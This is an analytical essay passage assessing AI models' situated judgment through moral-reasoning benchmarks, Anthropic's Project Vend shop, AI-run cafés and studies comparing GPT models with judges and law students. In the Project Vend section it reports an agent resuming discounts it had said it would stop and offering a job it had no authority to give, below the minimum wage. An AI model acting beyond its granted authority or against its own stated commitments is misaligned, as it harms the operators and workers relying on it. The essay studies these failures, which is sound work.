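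The same would happen if someone turned the case of the woman with the half-full pill box into a test question. The doctor who had ignored the box on his desk would probably give the right answer once the question mentioned it. A written case therefore tests weighing much more than noticing. It also supplies the local facts, and it cannot test carrying out a decision because it asks for no action.

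*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers of moral test cases make the important facts stand out. The writers include only details that obviously matter, use words such as "steal" and "lie" that already contain a judgment, and usually end with an explicit dilemma. Since people normally mention things for a reason, a reader can also assume that everything in the story is relevant.

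One example is about Emma, who reviews technology for a large online following. A company sends her a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. The case ends with the question of whether she should criticize it publicly and risk her relationship with the company, or stay silent. That question already includes most of the considerations, so a reader can name them just by repeating it.

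### Finding what matters among other details

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models do worse without this help. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published cases like Emma's. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, assigned them weights totaling 100, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and identified what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

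The second experiment used 12 new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a family that wants to adopt. It is a warm day, it has rained recently, and a train goes past. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes in them, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The children try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what else, if anything, Ethan should do, with no mention that the children may be neglected.

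The researchers estimated a number β for each model, which is 0 if it did exactly as well as the ordinary people. The chance that a judge would prefer the model's response to a person's is then:

> 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

These are the chances for identifying the relevant features, calculated from the published values of β:

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
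| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

No model did clearly worse than people on any point in the first experiment. In the second, three of the six models did clearly worse than people at noticing. Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which is a little strong, because the other three did not do clearly worse and Claude's responses went from winning slightly more than half of the comparisons to about two in five.

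Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing in the second experiment, but the researchers point out that each step depended on the one before. For example, someone who has not listed the thin children cannot weigh them. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which is roughly what we would expect if the models mainly had difficulty noticing.

The design favoured people in that the team kept only the best of several human responses to each case, so the models were compared with people at their most thoughtful. It also favoured the models in two ways. GPT-4o had rewritten the new cases before the team tested it on them, which may have helped it. The instructions also told every model that the questions would be about the moral aspects of the story, whereas someone in Ethan's situation would get no such warning.

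The judges may also have missed real differences. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the five points. Philosophers may have no advantage with cases like these, or people comparing two responses online may not see what a more careful writer noticed.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests whether models notice relevant facts, using questions with definite answers. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Any model could say, if asked, that the mechanic needs the boat, but a model that answers "walk" because the dock is close has failed to notice that the boat has to get there.

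Eight models averaged 40% on the five questions of this kind. GPT-4o and its smaller version got none right, so the other six averaged about 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 73%. On all 100 questions in the test, which cover 20 kinds of mistake, scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons at length before it answers.

The figures for a single kind of question are very rough. Tang reports asking each question ten times, but the totals imply three, so Claude's 73% is 11 correct answers out of 15. Tang also chose the questions to exploit known weaknesses, so the results cannot show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Every model failed three of the questions on every attempt. Those questions might reveal a weakness that all the models share, or they might just be bad questions. No people took the test, though a few volunteers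 could have settled the matter.

GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% on questions where the older GPT-4o had scored 39.7%. Letting models reason for longer added only about three points overall, but when someone's remark was really a request or sarcasm, it added 27 points for GPT-5.4 and 33 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models are therefore getting better at noticing what a short text implies, at least when the text contains the clue.

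### A test of wisdom that asks for vocabulary

A test can also make models look worse at practical judgment than they are. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 405 planning questions, in versions for China and for the United States. They conclude that the models have a "phronetic deficit", a lack of practical wisdom. The questions come in five levels, and they say the highest tests practical wisdom most directly. The models averaged 37.9% on that level and 89.6% on the lowest, which tests factual recall.

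A sample question from the highest level describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the name of this pattern, which is "Multiple nuclei model". A student who had revised the night before would answer correctly, but a planner with 30 years of experience who had forgotten the term would not. Aristotle's man who knows that chicken is wholesome would also do badly on a test like this, although he knows what to feed a patient.

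The scores also vary by country in a way that practical wisdom should not. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 82.7% at this level on the American questions and 17.3% on the Chinese ones. Its score on plain recall also dropped, from 97.5% to 40.7%, so the gap more likely reflects its knowledge of Chinese planning, or the way it handled the Chinese questions, than poorer judgment.

Anyone can download 22 of the 25 models tested, and the largest of these has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the best commercial models would probably score higher.

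The paper also sorts its questions by subject. The models averaged 65.6% on planning practice, the subject it connects most closely with phronesis, and 69.3% on their best subject. One of its charts compares these averages with an earlier, incorrect set, in which the gap between the two subjects was 24 points. The correction reduced the gap to less than four points, but the paper still describes practical judgment as something models persistently lack.

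The paper's better evidence comes from a panel of five planning experts who read the models' longer answers. In a dispute between preserving a neighbourhood and building affordable housing, models typically listed every consideration and then concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. They failed to weigh the considerations against each other, but the paper does not report how often this happened or how often human planners do the same.

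### A model behind the counter

Running a shop tests all four parts of situated judgment. In 2025, in the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the model lost money. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler.

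Some of Claudius's mistakes concerned local facts that it could have checked. When employees developed a craze for cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, models did at least as well as people at saying what else they would want to know about a case. But the researchers had asked them for this, while nobody asked Claudius what it needed to know before it quoted a price.

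Claudius also missed an obvious opportunity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. In another case, a customer pointed out that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero when the staff fridge beside the shop had the same drink for free. Claudius kept selling it, so it had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight.

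Claudius's clearest failure to act on a sound conclusion involved discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius called the point excellent and later announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. This resembles Gemma's mistake with the coloured buttons, except that Claudius acted against its conclusion several days after reaching it.

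Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also describes the second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a tool for setting reminders, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Claudius could look up prices in the first phase too, but it had to recognize for itself when it should. A simple rule about when to check removed much of the trouble, even though Kant was right that no rule can apply itself.

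Giving Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, helped less. Anthropic added Cash partly to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots.

Some of the remaining failures look like the one with the rental car. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were enthusiastic until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few shopkeepers would have known about the law either, but a model trained on so much text had very probably come across it and did not connect it with the proposal. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a guard at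 $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

These stories may understate the shopkeeper's judgment, because many of the customers were trying to trick it for fun. Wall Street Journal journalists later talked an AI vending machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most vending machine owners never face such a determined effort to ruin their business. Anthropic also didn't have a person run the same shop, so we don't know how much better a person would have done.

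### Shops and cafés in 2026

More recent evidence comes from the whole shops and cafés that Andon Labs went on to open with AI managers. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent that oversees other agents for purchasing, deliveries and customers. People still do the physical work. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

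One of these managers is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini and has managed a café in Stockholm since April. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with bakery suppliers. These jobs would take a new owner weeks, and Mona handled them well. It was worse at running the café day to day. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything the café sold.

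Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Once an order falls outside it, Mona can't take that order into account when placing new ones. This would explain the gloves well. A sensible person with severe amnesia might also keep buying gloves, and would need better records more than better judgment. It explains the tomatoes only if the menu had also fallen outside the context window.

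*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. But people often open cafés that lose money, and a bad location can make a café fail even under a good manager, so the gloves are better evidence about Mona's judgment than the losses are.

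Luna, the AI that manages a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, dismissed an employee in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have made the same decision sooner. But Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it before it acted. Once it had the policy and the record of late arrivals, it seems to have weighed them reasonably.

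The common claim that models judge particular situations poorly is therefore too broad for the models of 2026. It was already wrong about weighing considerations in 2024, at least when somebody had described the situation. It is partly right about noticing, although the models that Kilov and colleagues tested are now old and the newer ones in BrainBench did much better. It is most accurate for agents that work for weeks and have to keep track of local facts and stick to their decisions. Some of that weakness comes from limited memory, which developers may be able to fix with better records and reminders, as they partly did for Claudius. A reminder would not have helped with the onions, because somebody would first have had to realize that there was a law to look up.

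## Do AI judges decide like novices or like experienced judges?

In an appeal, lawyers for both sides find the relevant law and argue about it, and the judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to realize that there is a law to look up, so appeals mostly test how the judge weighs the arguments. Researchers have given the same appeal to experienced judges, law students and models. If practical wisdom comes from experience, as Aristotle thought, the judges should decide differently from the students, and the models may resemble one group more than the other.

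### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. An army chief had supplied ammunition and fuel to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not, and that he must go free if the law required it.

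The researchers gave each judge one of two real earlier decisions to consult as precedent. One held that help need not be specifically directed at a crime, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other held that it must be, which favoured acquittal. Neither decision was binding, but judges normally give such decisions some weight.

The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was, which doesn't affect whether the law requires specific direction. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and later chaired the United Serbia Party.

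The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, then gave the case to 91 students from elite US law schools and found that they responded to the precedent but not to the defendant.

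Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 times in each version. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that they report:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% (4 of 10) | about 91% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Acquittal | 83% (5 of 6) | about 60% | 80% |
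| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% (7 of 7) | about 92% | 96% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Acquittal | 88% (7 of 8) | about 61% | 72% |

Like the students, GPT-4o was influenced more by the precedent than by the defendant. Changing the precedent moved the rate at which it upheld convictions by 22 percentage points, while changing the defendant moved it by only 6, with Horvat's conviction upheld slightly more often. But GPT-4o still upheld the conviction 76% of the time when the precedent favoured acquittal. Posner and Saran suspect it had learned from its training text that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

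GPT-4o's resemblance to students looks weaker in the written reasons. Students discussed policy, such as how a ruling would affect future conduct, in 63% of their explanations. Judges did so in 16%, and GPT-4o never did. No explanation from any group mentioned sympathy.

The judges' results are also harder to interpret than they appear in the summary. (The table uses corrected data, because three judges had voted to reverse after giving reasons to affirm. In these data, the gap between the defendants is 37 points.) When the precedent favoured acquittal, the judges treated the two men almost identically. Nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the ten judges in the top row, six of whom freed Horvat against the precedent. Yet five of the six judges with a precedent in Horvat's favour upheld his conviction, which is strange if judges were looking for a way to help a remorseful man. Posner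 and Saran think the small sample may explain this, and it may explain some of the sympathy effect too.

### Telling the model to decide like a judge

Formalism means deciding cases by legal rules alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think they should. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by telling it that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant, and sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version of the case.

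They also gave GPT-4o a well-known article by Lon Fuller, in which five imaginary judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would free Horvat. But when told to decide the case using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it discussed the realities of modern warfare but still upheld the conviction. This resembles the behavior of the models that could define a concept but not use it, although a sincere realist might also have upheld the conviction.

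Posner and Saran (2025) reported "no success" with prompting in the first version of their article, posted in January 2025. In the published version, they report one exception. When GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision, the defendant's character affected its answer. They say this made GPT-4o more like the judges, but by their own description, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

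Of six newer models, only GPT-4.1 decided more like the judges than like the students. A few models showed some sympathy effect. GPT-4o had read the facts and briefs in full, and these contained the sympathetic details. This counts against Posner and Saran's suggestion that it missed those details because it read summaries of the longest documents.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been more formalist than either the students or the judges, so "closer to the students" is also a loose description of it. Its rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 points and from the judges' by about 60. A program that followed the precedent every time would get roughly the same figures, and the students were much less strict than that.

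### Which state's law?

The war-crimes case was so far from the judges' normal work that their experience may have helped them less than usual. Spamann's invitation, printed in the *Online Appendix*, told them he hoped they would be "completely unfamiliar with the applicable law". Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute.

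A woman suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law would give her at most $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Some judges had to imagine they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest had to imagine they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule and South Dakota's a standard, because a standard gives the judge more discretion. The researchers also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by making one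 a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the case to GPT-5 200 times. These are the rates at which it and the judges chose the law that the design counted as correct:

| Court | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 77% (10 of 13) | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | 46% (22 of 48) | 100% |
| Both | 52% (32 of 61) | 100% |

The overall figures of 100% and 52% are accurate, but the second depends on how many judges got each test. Nearly four-fifths got the vaguer one. If the judges had been split equally between the two tests, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 61%. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

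Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota departures were all errors. Under the standard, judges should consider where the injury and the careless driving happened, as well as where the friends lived. A judge could reasonably conclude that the place of the accident mattered more. If so, only the three departures in Wyoming clearly went against the law.

GPT-5 evidently based its answers on the law and didn't just favour one kind of answer, as GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the friends' home state every time, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming. No students took this test, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 decides like a novice. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or on the judges, which is another reason to be cautious about the sympathy effect in the war-crimes case.

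### Were the judges wise or mistaken?

The best argument that the judges were wise concerns the Kansas limit on damages. As the researchers read the law, it called for the limit in 28 of the 61 cases, but only 19 judges applied it. Those who didn't may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such limits, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment, because the limit violated the right to a jury trial. Two of the Wyoming judges came closest to practising what Aristotle called equity, because they openly invoked an exception for public policy to avoid the limit.

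However, concern for the victim cannot explain all the departures. Nineteen of the 29 avoided the limit, but the other 10 imposed it on a woman whom the law would have compensated in full. Many judges also made a plain mistake. The law considers where the friends lived when the accident happened. The driver moved to another state afterward, and in 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

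Habit or intuition may also have influenced the judges. Klerman and Spamann say in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary of the experiment posted by Lutzi (2023), that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. Most American courts used that rule until the 1960s.

Even the opinion that Posner and Saran quote to illustrate legitimate discretion is a doubtful example. The judge reasonably listed the case's many connections with Kansas, but also suggested that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there. Posner and Saran's appendix lists this as a factual error, since the driver had lived in Nebraska all his life.

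The war-crimes data fit bias better than wisdom. Horvat was more remorseful than Vuković, but he was also a Croat who had met with NATO to help enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, so some American judges may have favoured him because he had been on their side. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) point out in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people in a case.

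The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years, and the judges could only uphold the conviction or reverse it. A defender of the judges could reply that freeing him was therefore their only way to show mercy, but remorse is usually a reason for a shorter sentence, not an acquittal. Posner and Saran mention that a judge might take remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war. But none of the judges wrote this, and the agreed facts already included his knowledge of the crimes.

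Posner and Saran have a more general argument that the judges decided better than GPT-4o. The model decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks that students would make better judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But experienced judges could be better overall and still be worse in this respect. Similarly, experienced drivers may speed more than learners do, but speeding isn't part of what makes them better drivers.

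Neither experiment can settle the matter. The researchers chose sympathy because it was legally irrelevant, so it gave judges no legal reason to depart from the precedent. This design can reveal bias, but it cannot show that a departure was wise, because it includes no cases with independent evidence that a judge ought to depart.

Comparing models with the average judge does not solve this problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. By this measure, a judge who gave an unusual sentence for an excellent reason would look inaccurate.

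### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could show people and models the original text of statutes that a legislature later amended because they gave bad results in certain cases. Some would get an ordinary case, and others would get a case that the amendment exempted. In both kinds of case, the researchers would separately vary how sympathetic the person in the case was. The amendment is reasonable evidence of what the lawmakers would have wanted in the exempted cases, which is Aristotle's test for equity.

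The possible explanations would then predict different results:

| Kind of judge | Ordinary case | Case later exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Practically wise | Follows the statute | Makes an exception |
| Biased | Makes exceptions for sympathetic people | Makes exceptions for sympathetic people |
| Strictly formalist | Follows the statute | Follows the statute |
| Careless | Departs unpredictably | Departs unpredictably |

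A few questions about the facts would help identify careless judges, such as those who got the friends' home state wrong. Including students and judges with different amounts of experience would show whether people get better at recognizing exceptions over time.

A formalist could object that a judge should follow even a bad statute and leave the legislature to change it. The researchers should therefore ask separately whether the case deserves an exception and whether a judge has the authority to make one. If a model answered yes to the first question and no to the second, it would have identified the problem with the rule, and its strictness would reflect a view about the role of judges.

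The models must also not know about the amendments. To check for a similar problem, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the opening of the 2019 Kansas ruling, and it could not continue the text. If the new experiment passed such checks, a model that followed the statute every time, as GPT-5 did with the car accident, would decide the ordinary cases correctly but miss every exception.

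## Does this reverse the human pattern?

"The human pattern" could mean the order in which people learn, the strengths and weaknesses of the young, or the way abilities go together across a population. Models reverse part of the order of learning. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, yet one model bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of café staff, whereas most people can stock a kitchen and almost nobody can prove a famous conjecture. Models' strengths are, if anything, those of a clever young person. Abstract ability and wisdom are so loosely linked in people that a brilliant but unwise mind would not be a reversal.

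### From cases to general knowledge

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle traces human knowledge to perception. All animals perceive, and some also remember what they perceive, which makes them better at learning. In people, memories build into experience, and experience leads to craft and science.

Aristotle's example is medical. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates and many others. A person with the craft of medicine knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people with burning fevers. The general judgment comes after many individual cases.

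Aristotle adds that experience is in no way inferior to craft as a guide to action, and that experienced people succeed more often than those who have theory without experience. A doctor treats Callias, who happens to be a man, rather than man in general. So a doctor who knows the general rule but not the individual it covers will often fail to cure him. Even so, Aristotle says, we think the person with the craft is wiser, because he can teach it to others and knows why the remedy works, while the experienced person knows only that it works.

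Jimenez argues that experience plays much the same role in practical wisdom as in craft and science. If she is right, we should expect people to learn to judge whether an ageing father can live alone by first dealing with many ageing fathers.

A model learns partly in this order. It picks up the rules of English grammar from an enormous number of sentences, without anyone giving it the rules. But its training text contains general knowledge that is already worked out as well as individual cases, such as medical textbooks alongside somebody's letter about a grandfather. Other people have also done the perceiving and remembering, and have chosen what to write down. The model has therefore learned a great deal about old age in general before any user asks it about a particular father.

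Human students often learn in this order too. Many medical students spend years in lectures before they treat anybody, and Aristotle must have known people like them, since he compares the experienced with people who have only theory. The bigger difference is that a young doctor later remembers a mistake she made with Callias when she sees her next patient, whereas a model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it. Unless its developers give it notes or train it again, it has no more experience when it advises on its thousandth father than it had with the first.

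Calling the order of learning "reversed" is therefore half right. Like medical students, models get general knowledge before they deal with individuals, but they do not then build up experience as doctors do.

### Are models like clever young people?

Aristotle's young geometers have roughly the profile that people now attribute to models. If models do have it, they follow a human pattern rather than reverse it. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the psychologist Sam Johnson similarly says that AI is "increasingly resembling a child genius", and that we would not give the nuclear codes to the smartest person in the world if that person were a toddler.

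Some abstract abilities peak early. Pinker's *How Intelligence Shifts With Age* describes a study of 2,500 adults in 13 age groups who had taken standard intelligence and memory tests. The speed at which people take in and rearrange names, numbers and facts peaked at about 18 and then fell steeply.

Psychologists have also tried to measure wisdom. In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, one of the oldest tests, people think aloud about a short problem, such as "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away." Trained raters score the answers for knowledge of life and how to deal with its problems, and for attention to context, other people's values and uncertainty. Glück, Jäger and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* that scores rise steeply between the ages of 15 and 25 and then stay level until about 60. After that they tend to fall, partly because fluid intelligence,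 the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, declines.

Aristotle seems to have been right about teenagers. But he expected experience to keep improving judgment, and on this test the average 25-year-old does as well as the average 55-year-old.

Older people did better on another test. In *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues asked people to read about conflicts between groups or individuals and predict what would happen next. The older participants considered more perspectives, allowed more for compromise and recognised the limits of their knowledge more often than the young and middle-aged did, despite the decline in fluid intelligence. The review *Aging and wisdom* adds that the effect of age differed between Americans and Japanese.

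The effect is small, however. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.11 between age and scores on Grossmann's test. Across all tests of wisdom, it was 0.04. A correlation *r* is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the person who is higher on one is also higher on the other is:

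> 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

On Grossmann's test, the older of two people would reason more wisely about 53% of the time. Across all the tests, the figure is 51%, barely above chance. These studies compared people of different ages at one point in time, so they cannot show how anyone changes over a lifetime. Glück and colleagues think we can learn little from averages, because wisdom depends on how people reflect on their experience rather than how much they have had.

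Models from 2024 outscored adults on most tests of emotional intelligence and teamwork, although these were not the Berlin test. This fits poorly with Johnson's comparison of models to clever teenagers, which implies that they should do badly on written problems about life, where people improve so much between 15 and 25. The court experiments fit the comparison somewhat better, since GPT-4o responded to precedent much as law students did. Some mistakes do not fit it at all, such as failing to see that you must take a rental car with you to return it, which a teenager knows.

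Johnson's remark about the nuclear codes is a reasonable warning against giving power to something just because it is clever. But calling a model a "child genius" is misleading about which mistakes to expect, because models often do well where a teenager would struggle and fail at things a teenager can do.

### Do intelligent people judge better?

If intelligence and wisdom were strongly correlated in people, a model with one but not the other would be strange. Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between the two from 17 samples. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

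| What the studies compared | Correlation | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is the wiser |
|---|---|---|
| All tests of intelligence and wisdom | 0.12 | 54% |
| Intelligence and rated answers to problems | 0.15 | 55% |
| Intelligence and people's reports of their own wisdom | 0.03 (unclear) | 51% |
| Intelligence and the Berlin test | 0.22 | 57% |
| Intelligence and Grossmann's test | 0.05 (unclear) | 51% |
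| Fluid intelligence and wisdom | 0.07 | 52% |
| Crystallized intelligence and wisdom | 0.21 | 57% |

The two results marked "unclear" could easily be zero. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has learned, and researchers measure it with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Fluid intelligence is closer to what a mathematician uses to find a proof, and it had almost no connection with wisdom in these results. Openness to new ideas and experiences, a personality trait, predicted wisdom better than either kind of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.29.

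The true correlations are probably higher than these figures, because the tests of wisdom are poor. They usually correlate with each other at only 0.20 to 0.40. If two tests of the same quality correlate at 0.3, each correlates with the quality itself at about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3). The overall figure of 0.12 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.2, which is still weak.

Situational judgment tests are more closely related to intelligence. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Michael McDaniel and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 when people answer what they should do, and about 0.19 when they answer what they would do. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports a study in which researchers randomly gave 2,184 applicants to medical college one instruction or the other with the same situations. Again, answers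 about what one should do were more closely related to cognitive ability.

The test on which chatbots matched or beat pilot applicants was about what one should do, and we would expect an intelligent system to do well on that kind of judgment test. A question about what the test-taker would do comes closer to measuring whether it acts on its judgment, but a model's answer would only be a prediction of its own behaviour, and Claudius wrongly predicted that it would stop offering discounts.

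With links this weak, it is not unusual for a brilliant person to have ordinary judgment. About one person in 740 reaches an intelligence three standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.15, we should expect someone at that level to be only 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 standard deviations above average in wisdom, which is wiser than about two-thirds of people. About a third of people at that level would be less wise than average.

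Some groups of people even show a mild version of the profile that is supposed to make models strange. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) surveyed 2,145 people online and tested another 299 in person. People of higher social class, who tend to do better on abstract tests, reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people. This held when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, so it does not mean that intelligence itself makes people less wise.

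A reversal would mean that the models best at abstract problems had the worst judgment. Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4o at mathematics, and it also did much better on BrainBench's common-sense questions. But comparing older models with newer ones can mislead, because developers try to improve everything at once. Similarly, taller children know more words than shorter ones mainly because they are older. Comparing many models released in the same month, with differing mathematical ability, would be more informative. Until somebody does that, there is no good reason to think that abstract ability and judgment are negatively related in models.

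### Solomon's paradox

Judgment also varies within one person. King Solomon was famous for his wise advice, but he managed his own life badly enough to help ruin his kingdom. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) gives the modern example of Solomon Wachtler, a chief judge who wrote landmark opinions on spousal abuse and discrimination. He later pleaded guilty to harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter.

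Grossmann and Kross asked 104 students in relationships to imagine either that their partner had cheated on them or that their best friend's partner had cheated on the friend. The students then answered questions about how the relationship might develop. Their answers were scored for how much they recognised the limits of their knowledge, looked for compromise, considered other people's perspectives and saw several possible outcomes. Students who thought about a friend scored one standard deviation higher. Whether students imagined their own relationship or a friend's accounted for 25% of the variation in scores.

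In a second experiment with 120 students, some used their own name and "he" or "she" when thinking about an imagined problem of their own. A student named Anna, for example, would ask why Anna felt this way. These students reasoned about as wisely as those who thought about a friend, and more wisely than those who thought about themselves as "I".

The third experiment compared 267 adults aged 20 to 40 with 202 aged 60 to 80, and the problem they reasoned about was a betrayal by a friend or relative. People were again wiser about somebody else's trouble, although whose trouble it was now explained only about 5% of the variation in wise reasoning. Age had almost no correlation with wise reasoning, at −0.02 for people's own troubles and −0.002 for other people's. On this measure, decades more experience had not made the older group reason more wisely about betrayal.

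Some of the effect may come from the questions. One asked how important it was to get more information. People know their own relationships better than their friends', so they may need less information about them. Someone whose partner has cheated may also have good reasons not to compromise. But switching from "I" to a name still raised people's scores, even though it gave them no new information or reasons to compromise. At least part of the paradox therefore seems to come from being too close to the problem.

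A model that gives advice is always in the friend's position. It has no partner who could cheat on it and no father, so keeping some distance from the problem should be easier for it than for the user. This difference favours models, but it does not reverse the human pattern, because a reversal would require models to reason more wisely about their own affairs than about other people's.

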